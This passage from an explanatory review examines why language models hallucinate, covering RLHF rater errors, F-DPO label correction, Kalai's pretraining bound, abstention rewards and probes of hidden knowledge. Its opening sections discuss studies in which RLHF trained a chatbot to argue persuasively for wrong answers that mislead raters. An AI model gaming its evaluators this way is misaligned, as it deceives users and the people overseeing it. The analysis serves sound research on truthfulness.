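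They had made several changes at once, so they reran the new setup with the old restrictions on the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though both models were again missing most of the facts, so the new chatbot or the new instructions must have been enough to stop the decline. The critique's summary goes too far in attributing the decline entirely to the missing text.

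Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters. Their repaired model was right more often, but people might still have been fooled more easily by its remaining wrong answers than by those of the untrained model. They also didn't rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward, whose inputs had the same gap. In the programming experiment, they found that the study's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. It seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, since the reward would have favoured programs that passed only easy tests, whatever their length.

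Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were deliberate. They argued that a reward model without the passage resembles a person with no time to check a long document, and that many developers outside the biggest companies have to shorten texts during training. They also pointed out that they had never rewarded deception as such. Their comparison with hurried people is reasonable, but the paper presented the setup as ordinary RLHF without mentioning the shortened passages. A developer who wanted correct answers about a document would normally let the chatbot read it.

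### What a judge without the facts can reward

One result holds despite the dispute, and it doesn't depend on either experiment. If the reward model receives a question and an answer but not the story, its best prediction of whether a rater would approve is an average over all the stories the question could be about. For example, if a question asks whether some characters are robots or aliens, and an argument for "aliens" earns a reward of 1.2, it earns 1.2 whichever the story is about. RLHF can therefore raise the reward by changing how the argument reads, but not by checking the story.

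Truth still affects the reward indirectly if true and false answers tend to read differently. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent at first, so a preference for consistent arguments would have favoured correct answers. Once the chatbot learned to argue consistently for wrong answers, consistency no longer distinguished them from correct ones. The same could happen to any surface feature that a hurried rater relies on, such as exact figures.

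Questions about the real world are a less extreme case than the reading experiment, because a reward model may have learned in pretraining that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it can't have learned the plot of a story it was never given. The reading experiment is therefore a poor stand-in for questions about famous facts and a better one for questions like Adam Kalai's birthday, where the rater is unlikely to know the answer and the reward model is unlikely to have learned it.

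Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, and question only how strong the effect is with paid annotators.

The programming and reading experiments also suggest that the miss rate can change during training. With the values used earlier for comparing guesses with "I don't know" (a of 0.95 and d of 0.1), a wrong guess wins 45% of comparisons at the reading task's miss rate before task-specific training (41.0%) and 65% at its miss rate afterwards (65.1%). Developers who collected new labels after training would be rewarding wrong guesses that the same raters had mostly rejected before. OpenAI gathered some of InstructGPT's comparisons from models that had already been through RLHF. The two-option reading task exaggerates the numbers, but a miss rate measured on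 an untrained model's answers could be too low for a trained model's.

### Training on corrected labels

Another way to test the third premise is to correct the labels and see whether hallucination falls. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, using a version of DPO called F-DPO. They imagine a rater comparing two answers about Australia's capital. One answer confidently names Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", and the other just says Canberra. If the rater picks Sydney, ordinary DPO makes that answer more likely.

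F-DPO first uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label every answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them, so Canberra becomes the preferred answer. If both answers are factual or both are hallucinated, it keeps the original preference.

The method also demands a larger gap between true and false answers. Let D be the implied reward of the winning answer minus that of the losing one. Ordinary DPO applies the penalty −ln σ(D) to each pair. When the winner is factual and the loser is not, F-DPO uses

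−ln σ(D − βλ)

where β is the constant from DPO and λ sets the size of the extra margin. The researchers recommend a λ of 100. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the margin is 10.

The margin matters because DPO normally gives little weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. A pair's weight is 1 minus the σ term. At a D of 3, the weight is 0.05 in ordinary DPO and 0.999 in F-DPO, about 20 times as large. After the swaps, 20,000 of the 45,000 training pairs had a factual winner and a hallucinated loser, so the margin shifts much of the training towards telling true answers from false ones.

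In the main result, F-DPO cut the hallucination rate of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B on test prompts from 42.4% to 8.4%. Most of that drop did not come from correcting labels. The researchers also trained five models with each part of the method on its own, and the table gives the resulting hallucination rates.

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | Labels corrected | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
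| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

Comparing the columns for ordinary DPO and corrected labels comes closest to the ideal test, because the training differs only in which answer counts as the winner. Correcting the labels lowered the hallucination rate in all five models, by 2.2 to 6.2 percentage points. The 2.2-point drop for Qwen3-8B was 7% of the errors that remained after ordinary DPO, while the 4.4-point drop for Qwen2.5-14B was more than half of that model's remaining errors.

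All the rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 test answers per model. If so, the 2.2-point difference for Qwen3-8B is only 11 answers and could easily be chance. A consistent fall across five models is less likely to be chance. Chaduvula and colleagues don't report how many labels they swapped, so the benefit per corrected label is unknown.

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in four of these five models and in the small Gemma-2-2B, where it rose from 9.8% to 14.2%. It lowered the rate in Qwen3-8B and in the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. These models had already been through their developers' own training, so the increases show the effect of one more round of training on this particular dataset. They don't contradict the finding that InstructGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3.

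The formula suggests that the margin-only runs effectively removed the worst labels as well as strengthening the good ones. When the preferred answer in a pair is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the margin changes sign, and the penalty becomes −ln σ(D + βλ). With βλ at 10, that is almost zero, so the pair has practically no influence on training. If the code follows the formula, the effect of strengthening good labels can't be separated from the effect of removing bad ones. Corrected labels may therefore matter more than their own column suggests.

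### What else changed besides the labels

F-DPO's corrected labels come from a language model with strict instructions to mark an answer as hallucinated if it is vague, incomplete or unverifiable, even when nothing in it is false. They are therefore not gold labels, and some swaps will have penalized answers for being vague rather than false.

The original human and automated judges were also choosing the better answer, while GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was factual. A swap can therefore correct either a factual mistake or a preference for the fuller answer. The experiment supports the claim that preference labels contain avoidable falsehoods, but it can't show how many of them began as factual mistakes.

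GPT-4o-mini also graded the results, scoring each answer from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5. A model trained on GPT-4o-mini's judgments could have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Chaduvula and colleagues compared its scores with human ones on a sample and found a correlation of 0.8, though people may overlook some of the same errors.

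The grader's factuality scores also reflected whether an answer was harmful. One test prompt asks for help with breaking an agency's encryption. The model trained with ordinary DPO complied, and the grader gave it a factuality score of 1, with the explanation that the answer promoted illegal acts. The F-DPO model declined and received a 9. If many test prompts were like this, part of the measured drop in hallucination came from an increase in refusals.

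F-DPO's results were weaker on other tests. Qwen3-8B, which improved the most on the researchers' own test set, did not improve on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions. Its hallucination rate there was only 1.7% before training, compared with 2.0% after ordinary DPO and 3.0% after F-DPO. Its 42.4% rate on the researchers' test set seems to reflect something unusual about those prompts or its replies to them, since the grader also rated 49% of the replies as unhelpful. Llama-3.2-1B did improve on AlpacaEval with F-DPO, from 11.0% to 9.0%, while ordinary DPO raised its rate to 15.0%.

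TruthfulQA has an answer key, so scoring it doesn't rely on GPT-4o-mini. When Qwen2.5-14B had to pick the one true answer, it was right 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. This is good evidence that F-DPO as a whole makes a model more truthful, but there is no matching figure for corrected labels alone.

The same test is a reason to be cautious about other before-and-after comparisons. Training Qwen2.5-14B to imitate example answers lowered its score to 37.1%, and using only answers labelled as factual still lowered it to 39.3%. False examples are therefore unlikely to explain most of the loss. The supervised stage in *More RLHF, More Trust?* may have reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA for similar reasons, even if its example answers contained few errors.

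Finally, a language model made many of F-DPO's false answers by inserting two or three subtle errors into correct ones. Such errors may be easier to learn from than those that chatbots make unprompted. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, compared false answers that models had produced naturally with ones written on request. Reward models were worst at recognising the natural errors. A chatbot trained largely on inserted errors might therefore learn to avoid errors of that kind but still make its own.

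### False statements inside good answers

Swapping labels can't help when both answers are false. F-DPO's training set had 10,000 such pairs, 22% of the total, and on each of them the model learns to prefer one hallucinated answer to another. Without these pairs, three of the five models tested did worse and two did better. For example, the hallucination rate rose from 0.8% to 2.4% for Qwen2.5-14B but fell from 8.2% to 6.2% for Qwen2-7B. The pairs may have taught at least some models something useful about clarity or relevance that made up for the falsehoods.

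A single label also covers a whole answer, so when a mostly true answer is preferred, DPO makes its false sentences more likely too. According to Chaduvula and colleagues, Mask-DPO reduces the influence of hallucinated passages so the model can still learn from the rest of the answer. It needs more detailed labels and more computing than F-DPO.

Raters can supply that detail themselves. For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), raters marked the mistakes in each answer and then corrected them. The researchers used 2,835 examples to train separate reward models for different categories of error. They also built preference pairs from the corrected answers. When raters mark mistakes directly, they don't have to weigh truth against style in a single choice. This could help with errors that raters notice but tolerate, though errors they don't notice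 remain unmarked.

Another early approach added outside facts to the reward model's training data. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes reward models trained mostly on human ratings, plus some artificial comparisons built from FEVER, a dataset of claims that fact-checkers had marked as supported or refuted by evidence. The aim was to make the reward model better at recognising whether a quotation supports an answer, which the reward models in the reading experiment could not check.

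FactTune and FLAME, two methods from 2024, build factuality into the reward more directly. According to Chaduvula and colleagues, FactTune ranks answers by factuality and penalises false ones, while FLAME has separate rewards for factuality and for following instructions. Both replace or supplement the ordinary preference label, so an improvement could come from asking explicitly about truth, from a more accurate judge, or both.

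Some of the benefit of better labels might also be lost between the reward model and the chatbot. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that when small language models were trained for factuality, relevance and completeness, more accurate reward models didn't always produce better language models. The models belonged to the older T5 family, so the result may not hold for modern chatbots. It does mean that gains in reward model accuracy, like those measured in the label-corruption tests, can't be treated as gains in truthfulness.

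Comparing expert labels with crowd labels would avoid many of these complications. Both groups would judge the same pairs under the same instructions, and developers would train one copy of a model on each set of labels. Such experiments are hard to find. Wen and colleagues' run with correct rewards is a partial substitute, but it relied on answer keys and test suites, which don't exist for most questions people ask chatbots. Expert labels would also contain errors. Medical professionals missed most of the errors in chatbot answers about health, so a model trained on their preferences might do little better than one trained on the crowd's unless the experts also had time and sources.

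## Capability limits: false answers that no rater caused

A chatbot whose training data didn't include Adam Kalai's birthday couldn't give the right date, even if its labels were perfect. Any estimate of how much hallucination comes from rater error has to exclude such cases.

### What a model can't answer

A false answer reflects a capability limit if the model lacks the knowledge or reasoning to give the true one. Better labels or scoring wouldn't produce the true answer unless they also gave the model new facts or skills, though they might still teach it to say "I don't know". A capability limit therefore explains why the model didn't give the true answer, but not why it gave a false one instead of admitting it didn't know.

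A model may give a false answer because it never learned the fact, because it learned the fact but fails to retrieve it, or because it has all the facts but reasons badly.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) proposed a practical test of whether a model has learned a fact. They asked PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, each question with ten different sets of four example questions and answers. For each set, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, giving 170 answers per question. If none was right, they counted the fact as unknown. About 36% of the facts in their dataset, drawn from Wikidata, were unknown to the model by this test. For example, when asked where Benedict is, the model gave answers such as Louisiana and New Mexico, but never the correct one, Hubbard County.

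For another 17% of the facts, the right answer appeared among the random samples but was never the most likely one. For instance, the model usually gave the wrong occupation for Scott McGrew but sometimes gave the right one, "journalist". The model may have learned some of these facts without being able to retrieve them reliably. Other right answers may have been lucky guesses, since journalism is a common occupation and 160 samples allow many guesses.

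Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for retrieval failures in more recent models. They described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which person the text was about. They also tested the deciding facts in separate questions. With little thinking time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist in 23.9% of 2,925 cases. It answered both separate questions correctly in 61% of those errors and got both wrong in only 1.3%. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the error rate fell to 0.17%. The model could evidently compare the two people, so its main difficulty was recalling the deciding fact when it was needed. The researchers chose confusable pairs, so these rates don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

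Models also make errors on questions that require no outside facts. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. The miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK are a similar error. Kalai and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3 receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

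Retrieval failures are the hardest of these to classify as limits, because training or extra thinking can sometimes fix them. Extra thinking cut Claude's error rate on the scientists from 23.9% to 6.2%. Better training may therefore help a model state facts it has already learned, but it can't help with facts the model never learned.

### Why pretraining alone produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model will make some errors even if its training text contains none. Their proof links writing valid statements to the simpler task of recognising them.

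Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, with |V| and |E| standing for how many there are of each. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training text and half are random picks from E. To make the language model take the quiz, count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as rejected otherwise. If c is the share of the quiz that the model gets wrong, then

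error rate when writing ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between the share of the model's output that the model would accept and the share of the training text it would accept.

The proof considers the two possible mistakes on the quiz separately. Suppose the model accepts a tenth of the false statements. Each accepted false statement has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model writes.

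If the model rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training text, and δ is zero, then a tenth of the model's own output also falls in the rejected group. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid statements in that group can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output. Errors must make up the rest of the tenth. The formula has a factor of 2 because each kind of mistake affects only half the quiz.

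The simplest example is a model that has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It therefore classifies all the false dates correctly and the true one incorrectly, which makes c one half and δ zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks dates at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

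Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will lack this kind of knowledge. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear only once, then roughly 20% of birthday statements in fresh text will be about people whose birthdays the training text left out. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appeared once, but their number indicates how many others are missing.

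The full bound for such facts subtracts some corrections from the singleton rate s, the share of statements whose fact appears once:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of statements in the training data. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the bound is about 18% for 100 million birthday statements but only about 8% for one million, so the simple rule of "at least 20%" holds only for a very large body of text. The rule also assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that people ask about the same mix of subjects as the training text covers. Users who mainly asked about obscure people would see more errors.

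Kalai and colleagues apply the same approach to models that are too simple for their task. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from the previous two. After "was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability whether the sentence began "She lost it and" or "He lost it and". If the two openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

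### What the bound leaves unexplained

The bound applies to base models, and a model can avoid error by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The δ term in their formula accounts for abstention. If the training text always gave a date and the model always abstained, δ would be 1 and the bound would fall below zero.

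Pretraining discourages a large δ, because the model could predict its training text better by adjusting its probabilities to match the text. Later training can weaken that match. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, meaning that its probabilities matched how often it was right, but it was less well calibrated afterwards.

DeepSeek-V3 had not learned Kalai's birthday, which explains why it didn't give the right date but not why it gave a date at all. Raters may have taught it to guess, but a model can also learn to guess without them.

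### Hallucination after training without raters

Developers can use verifiable rewards to train a model without raters' preferences. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six reasoning models, which had been trained with such rewards or had imitated a model that was, with six models that had not. They used TruthfulQA, a Chinese test called HalluQA, and part of HaluEval, in which a model must pick the correct one of two answers. The reasoning models had higher hallucination rates. The table gives error rates for three of these pairs and for a pair from OpenAI that the researchers tested separately.

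| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 47% → 55% | 29% → 48% | 41% → 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63% → 93% | 62% → 88% | 68% → 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74% → 91% | 63% → 85% | 88% → 95% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 41% → 38% | 37% → 30% | 47% → 44% |

OpenAI's reasoning model did better than its ordinary one, so the increase isn't universal. The largest increases were in the "distilled" models, which learned by imitating R1's written reasoning and had no reinforcement learning of their own at that stage. Some of the HaluEval error rates are also suspiciously high. Random guessing between two answers would be wrong 50% of the time, so an error rate of 88% suggests that the model strongly favored the false answers or often failed to reply in the expected form.

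Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps. They blame rewards that depend only on the final answer. If right answers are rare, the model gets almost no guidance apart from an occasional large correction. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, every attempt earns zero, so training has nothing better to reinforce and the model could keep giving that answer. These arguments explain why errors might persist, but they explain less convincingly why a model would make more errors than before.

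Li and Ng added a reward for factual reasoning, using an automatic checker that compared each sentence of a model's reasoning with passages from Wikipedia. After training with this reward and on mathematics problems, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B made fewer errors on TruthfulQA, with its error rate falling from 62% to 42%, and its mathematics improved too. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes a similar approach for longer answers. Reinforcement learning with automatic fact checks reduced the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six tests, and the answers became more detailed.

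### Losing the ability to say "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, made a cleaner comparison by testing the same models before and after training. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They tested the models on problems with no answer, such as a question that asks about the length of a speech without saying how long the speaker has. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know.

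In one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable problems before training and 8% after. All the training problems had answers, so "I don't know" had never earned a reward. No rater had approved a false answer or expressed a dislike of abstention.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining them. The model then declined 85% of the problems in that test. It also declined 99% of 1,032 unanswerable questions about facts, such as where all aliens are located, although it had trained only on mathematics. But Shi and colleagues didn't test it on factual questions that do have answers, so it might have learned to recognise unanswerable questions or just to decline questions outside mathematics.

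The improvement came with a drop in accuracy, from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems. The smallest model hardly learned to abstain until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data.

Automatic labels can also be wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini created the unanswerable problems by altering ordinary ones. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged that about 87% of the alterations had worked. In some of the remaining cases, training probably rewarded the model for declining a problem it could have solved.

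The habit of always answering can spread to other tasks. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites work by Yin and colleagues on models that can call software tools. Training on GSM8K, which involves no tools, made models more likely to hallucinate a tool call when no suitable tool was available. DPO reduced the problem only by making the models less useful.

### Rewards that credit abstention

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same starting models on the same set of factual questions with two different rewards. One reward gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They then tested the models on four sets of questions. The table shows average results for these models, and for models trained to imitate correct answers, when they had no documents to consult.

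| Training | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Qwen abstained | Llama right | Llama wrong | Llama abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Imitating correct answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reward with credit for abstaining | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

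The right-or-wrong reward produced more right answers and more wrong ones, because the models almost stopped abstaining. Compared with that reward, giving credit for abstaining cut Llama's wrong answers by about two-thirds and its right answers by six percentage points. The model still didn't know most of the answers, and training had mainly changed what it did in those cases.

The training method, GRPO, generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose one answer is "I don't know" and another is a false date. Under the right-or-wrong reward, both score −1, so training favours neither. If abstaining scores 0 instead, the average is −0.5 and training favours "I don't know". If most of the group's answers are right, the average is above 0 and training discourages abstaining. The same reward can therefore encourage abstaining on questions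 the model usually gets wrong and discourage it on those it usually gets right.

Penalizing wrong answers more than abstentions can go wrong early in training. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group with one abstention and one wrong answer, the abstention gets +1 and the wrong answer gets −1, whether the penalty is 1 point or 10. *KARL* (2026) reports that groups containing only abstentions and wrong answers can push a model to abstain on nearly everything. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that group.

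*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of this collapse and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise errors. The fix it suggests resembles a method from Damani and colleagues that rewards the model both for being correct and for stating its confidence accurately.

### Why rater error can still do harm

The experiments of Shi and Wei and their colleagues show that hallucination can increase without any new rater mistakes. They don't show that rater error is harmless, because hallucination can have more than one cause.

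Rater error could also undermine Wei and colleagues' reward, which is meant to encourage abstention but works only if something can identify the wrong answers. If raters did this and approved a share m of the wrong answers, a wrong guess would earn 2m − 1 points on average. When m is above 50%, that is more than the 0 points for abstaining. Two studies of raters found that they missed roughly 80% of wrong answers, and at that rate the reward would encourage false answers.

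The experiments without raters also used questions with short, known answers. For questions without an answer key, developers still depend on raters or on automatic checkers, which also make errors.

### True answers that the model didn't know

Even true example answers may cause hallucination if they state facts the model hasn't learned, such as that Benedict is in Hubbard County. Researchers had suspected this, and Gekhman and colleagues tested it in 2024.

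Researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on equal-sized sets of true answers, varying the share of facts the model didn't know. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned them all, but its answers to other questions had become worse. Stopping after five to ten passes, when it had learned few of the unknown facts, avoided most of this harm.

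The damage was greatest when all the training facts were unknown. On test questions that the original model had consistently answered correctly, accuracy was 95.6% if training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes. Although every training answer was true, the model became worse at stating facts it already knew. The effect also spread to other kinds of questions. For example, training on where places are could make a model less accurate about who founded a company.

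Gekhman and colleagues summarised the results with a simple formula:

test accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the set is known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. If it also learns the unknown half, its score should fall to about 36.4%.

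Replacing the training answers the model didn't know with "I don't know" reduced false answers considerably. With early stopping and a training set made up of half known and half unknown answers, the model originally answered every test question and got 57% wrong. After the replacement, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, so about 22% of all its replies were false. Correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36% of all replies.

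The study used one model and short answers, but later work supports its main finding. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, training Qwen to imitate correct answers raised its rate of wrong answers from 61.4% to 78.7%, almost entirely because it stopped abstaining. Llama also gave fewer right answers after this training. Unknown facts may not be the only cause, because the same kind of training cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from 83.0% to 16.3%. A model that learns to imitate brief factual answers may also stop working through problems.

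*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two possible mechanisms from other research. Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, it imitates the training answers about facts it didn't know. If those answers confidently named a place, the model will name one too. Sun and colleagues found that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts, so a model that has just learned the answer "Hubbard County" might use it where it doesn't belong.

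Training on more accurate examples can make a model less accurate. Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues that compared training a model on its own answers with training it on answers written with the help of retrieved documents. The document-based answers reduced factual accuracy, probably because they introduced facts the model didn't know. Because of this risk, Meta's developers tried to match Llama 3's example answers to what it had learned in pretraining.

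A label's effect therefore depends on what the model already knows as well as on whether the label is true. "Hubbard County" is the correct answer to the question about Benedict, but "I don't know" was a safer answer to train PaLM 2-S on. Raters who write example answers usually can't tell which facts the model has learned, so even answers they have fully checked can train it to guess.

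## Hidden knowledge: measuring what a model knows

A model that gives a false answer may still hold the true one in some form, as PaLM 2-S may have done with some of the facts it usually got wrong. A capability limit explains a false answer only if the model lacked the true one. Researchers have several ways to check whether a model holds the true answer, but none is conclusive.

### Asking in other words

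The simplest way to check whether a model knows a fact is to ask again in different words. The prompt should also discourage abstention, because a model that answers "I don't know" may still know the fact. Epoch AI, a research group, gives such a prompt on its results page for *SimpleQA Verified*, a test of obscure facts. The prompt begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and states that wrong answers carry no penalty.

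If the model answers correctly when the question is reworded, it had the fact and the first wording failed to elicit it. If it is wrong every time, it may lack the fact, or none of the wordings may have elicited it.

Reversing a question affects a model's recall much more than paraphrasing it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Paraphrasing made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons, but reversing a question did. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text, and 74% when the question reversed that order.

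The researchers tested which facts a model had stored by showing it the Wikipedia passage up to the missing name, then asking it either to continue the text or to answer a question about it. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's eight attempts at either task were right. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without extended thinking, and 11% to 12% with it.

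The definitions account for part of that gap. A model was counted as having stored a fact if it passed either of two tasks, but as able to recall it only if it answered all four ordinary questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all four right only 66% of the time. Even so, the difference between stored and unstored facts seems real. In models built for extended thinking, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the model had failed to recall, but at most 20% of the facts it hadn't stored.

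Some errors about obscure subjects may come from poor recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones. It recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Even rarely visited Wikipedia pages are probably in the training text, but Adam Kalai's birthday may not be.

### One question, 100 answers

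Another check is to ask the same question many times. Suppose a model gives a minor poet's birthday as 3 July in 55 of 100 attempts, the true date of 9 October in four, and other dates in 41. A model that picked dates at random would give the true one four or more times in fewer than one in 5,000 sets of 100 attempts, so this model probably has some information about the date, although it seldom gives the right answer.

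Four right answers in 100 would be no evidence of knowledge if the model had to give only the month, because random guesses would be right about eight times. Models also guess some dates, such as 1 January, more often than others. To allow for this, a researcher could ask for the birthdays of invented poets and count how often the model answers 9 October.

If a model never gives the right answer, that is weak evidence that it lacks the fact. A model that gives the true date 2% of the time has a 13% chance of never giving it in 100 attempts. Scattered wrong dates would suggest guessing, as with Kalai's birthday, but 55 repetitions of 3 July suggest that something in the model's training favoured that date.

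### Choosing between candidates

A model may recognise a right answer that it can't produce. Calderon and colleagues also rewrote their questions as multiple choice, with three plausible wrong options. They asked each question eight times and put the right answer in each position twice, so a model that always chose the first option would score 25%. In this format, none of the 13 models did worse on the reversed questions than on the direct ones. The models had evidently stored the link between the two names, even when they couldn't produce one name from the other.

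One correct answer to a four-option question proves little, because a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Researchers can correct for guessing over many questions. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, it will score about k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 70% implies that it knows about 60%. Implausible options would make this estimate too high, because the model could rule them out without knowing the answer.

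Choosing a wrong answer when the right one is shown is better evidence of ignorance than failing to recall the right answer. But a model can know the relevant facts and still choose wrongly, as in the tests with similar scientists. Hu and colleagues found error rates from 2.5% to 37.2% in those tests, across eight combinations of model and thinking time.

### The model before and after training

Comparing the finished chatbot with its base model can show when a true answer was lost. If the base model gives the true answer and the chatbot doesn't, the later training is responsible, though not necessarily because a rater made a mistake. For example, prolonged fine-tuning on true but unfamiliar facts made PaLM 2-S lose correct answers. If neither version gives the true answer, the later training probably didn't remove it, though raters may still have encouraged the chatbot to guess.

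The base and chat versions of a model need different prompts, which makes them harder to compare. Base models continue text, so they may not answer a question, while chatbots may add a comment instead of completing a sentence. Partly for this reason, Calderon and colleagues tested storage with both a sentence to complete and a question. A researcher who used only one format could mistake trouble with the format for missing knowledge.

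### Confidence

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes two ways to measure calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. One is to ask the model for its best guess and its confidence as a percentage. A well-calibrated model that gives 75% confidence for each of 200 answers should get 150 of them right. The OpenAI models tested consistently overstated their confidence.

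The other way is to ask each question 100 times and treat the frequency of an answer as the model's confidence in it. For all the models, more frequent answers were more often right, and for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, frequency and accuracy roughly matched. Of all the answers such a model gives 55% of the time, including 3 July, about 45% would be wrong.

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to words. They can use the probability of the answer, though this may be low only because it is split among several ways of writing the same answer, such as "9 October" and "October 9th". Or they can show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability the model assigns to "correct".

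Low confidence in a false answer suggests that the model could have abstained, so better labels or scoring might have prevented the false statement. It doesn't show whether the model knew the true answer. High confidence in a false answer gives no sign that the model could have abstained, and may indicate a misconception. Stated confidence is the least reliable of these measures for tracing errors to raters, because training on preference pairs can raise it.

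### Reading internal states

As a model reads a question and an answer, it computes lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can train a classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the answer is right. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used a probe to look for hidden knowledge, meaning facts that can be recovered from a model's hidden states even though the model doesn't reliably state them.

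They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

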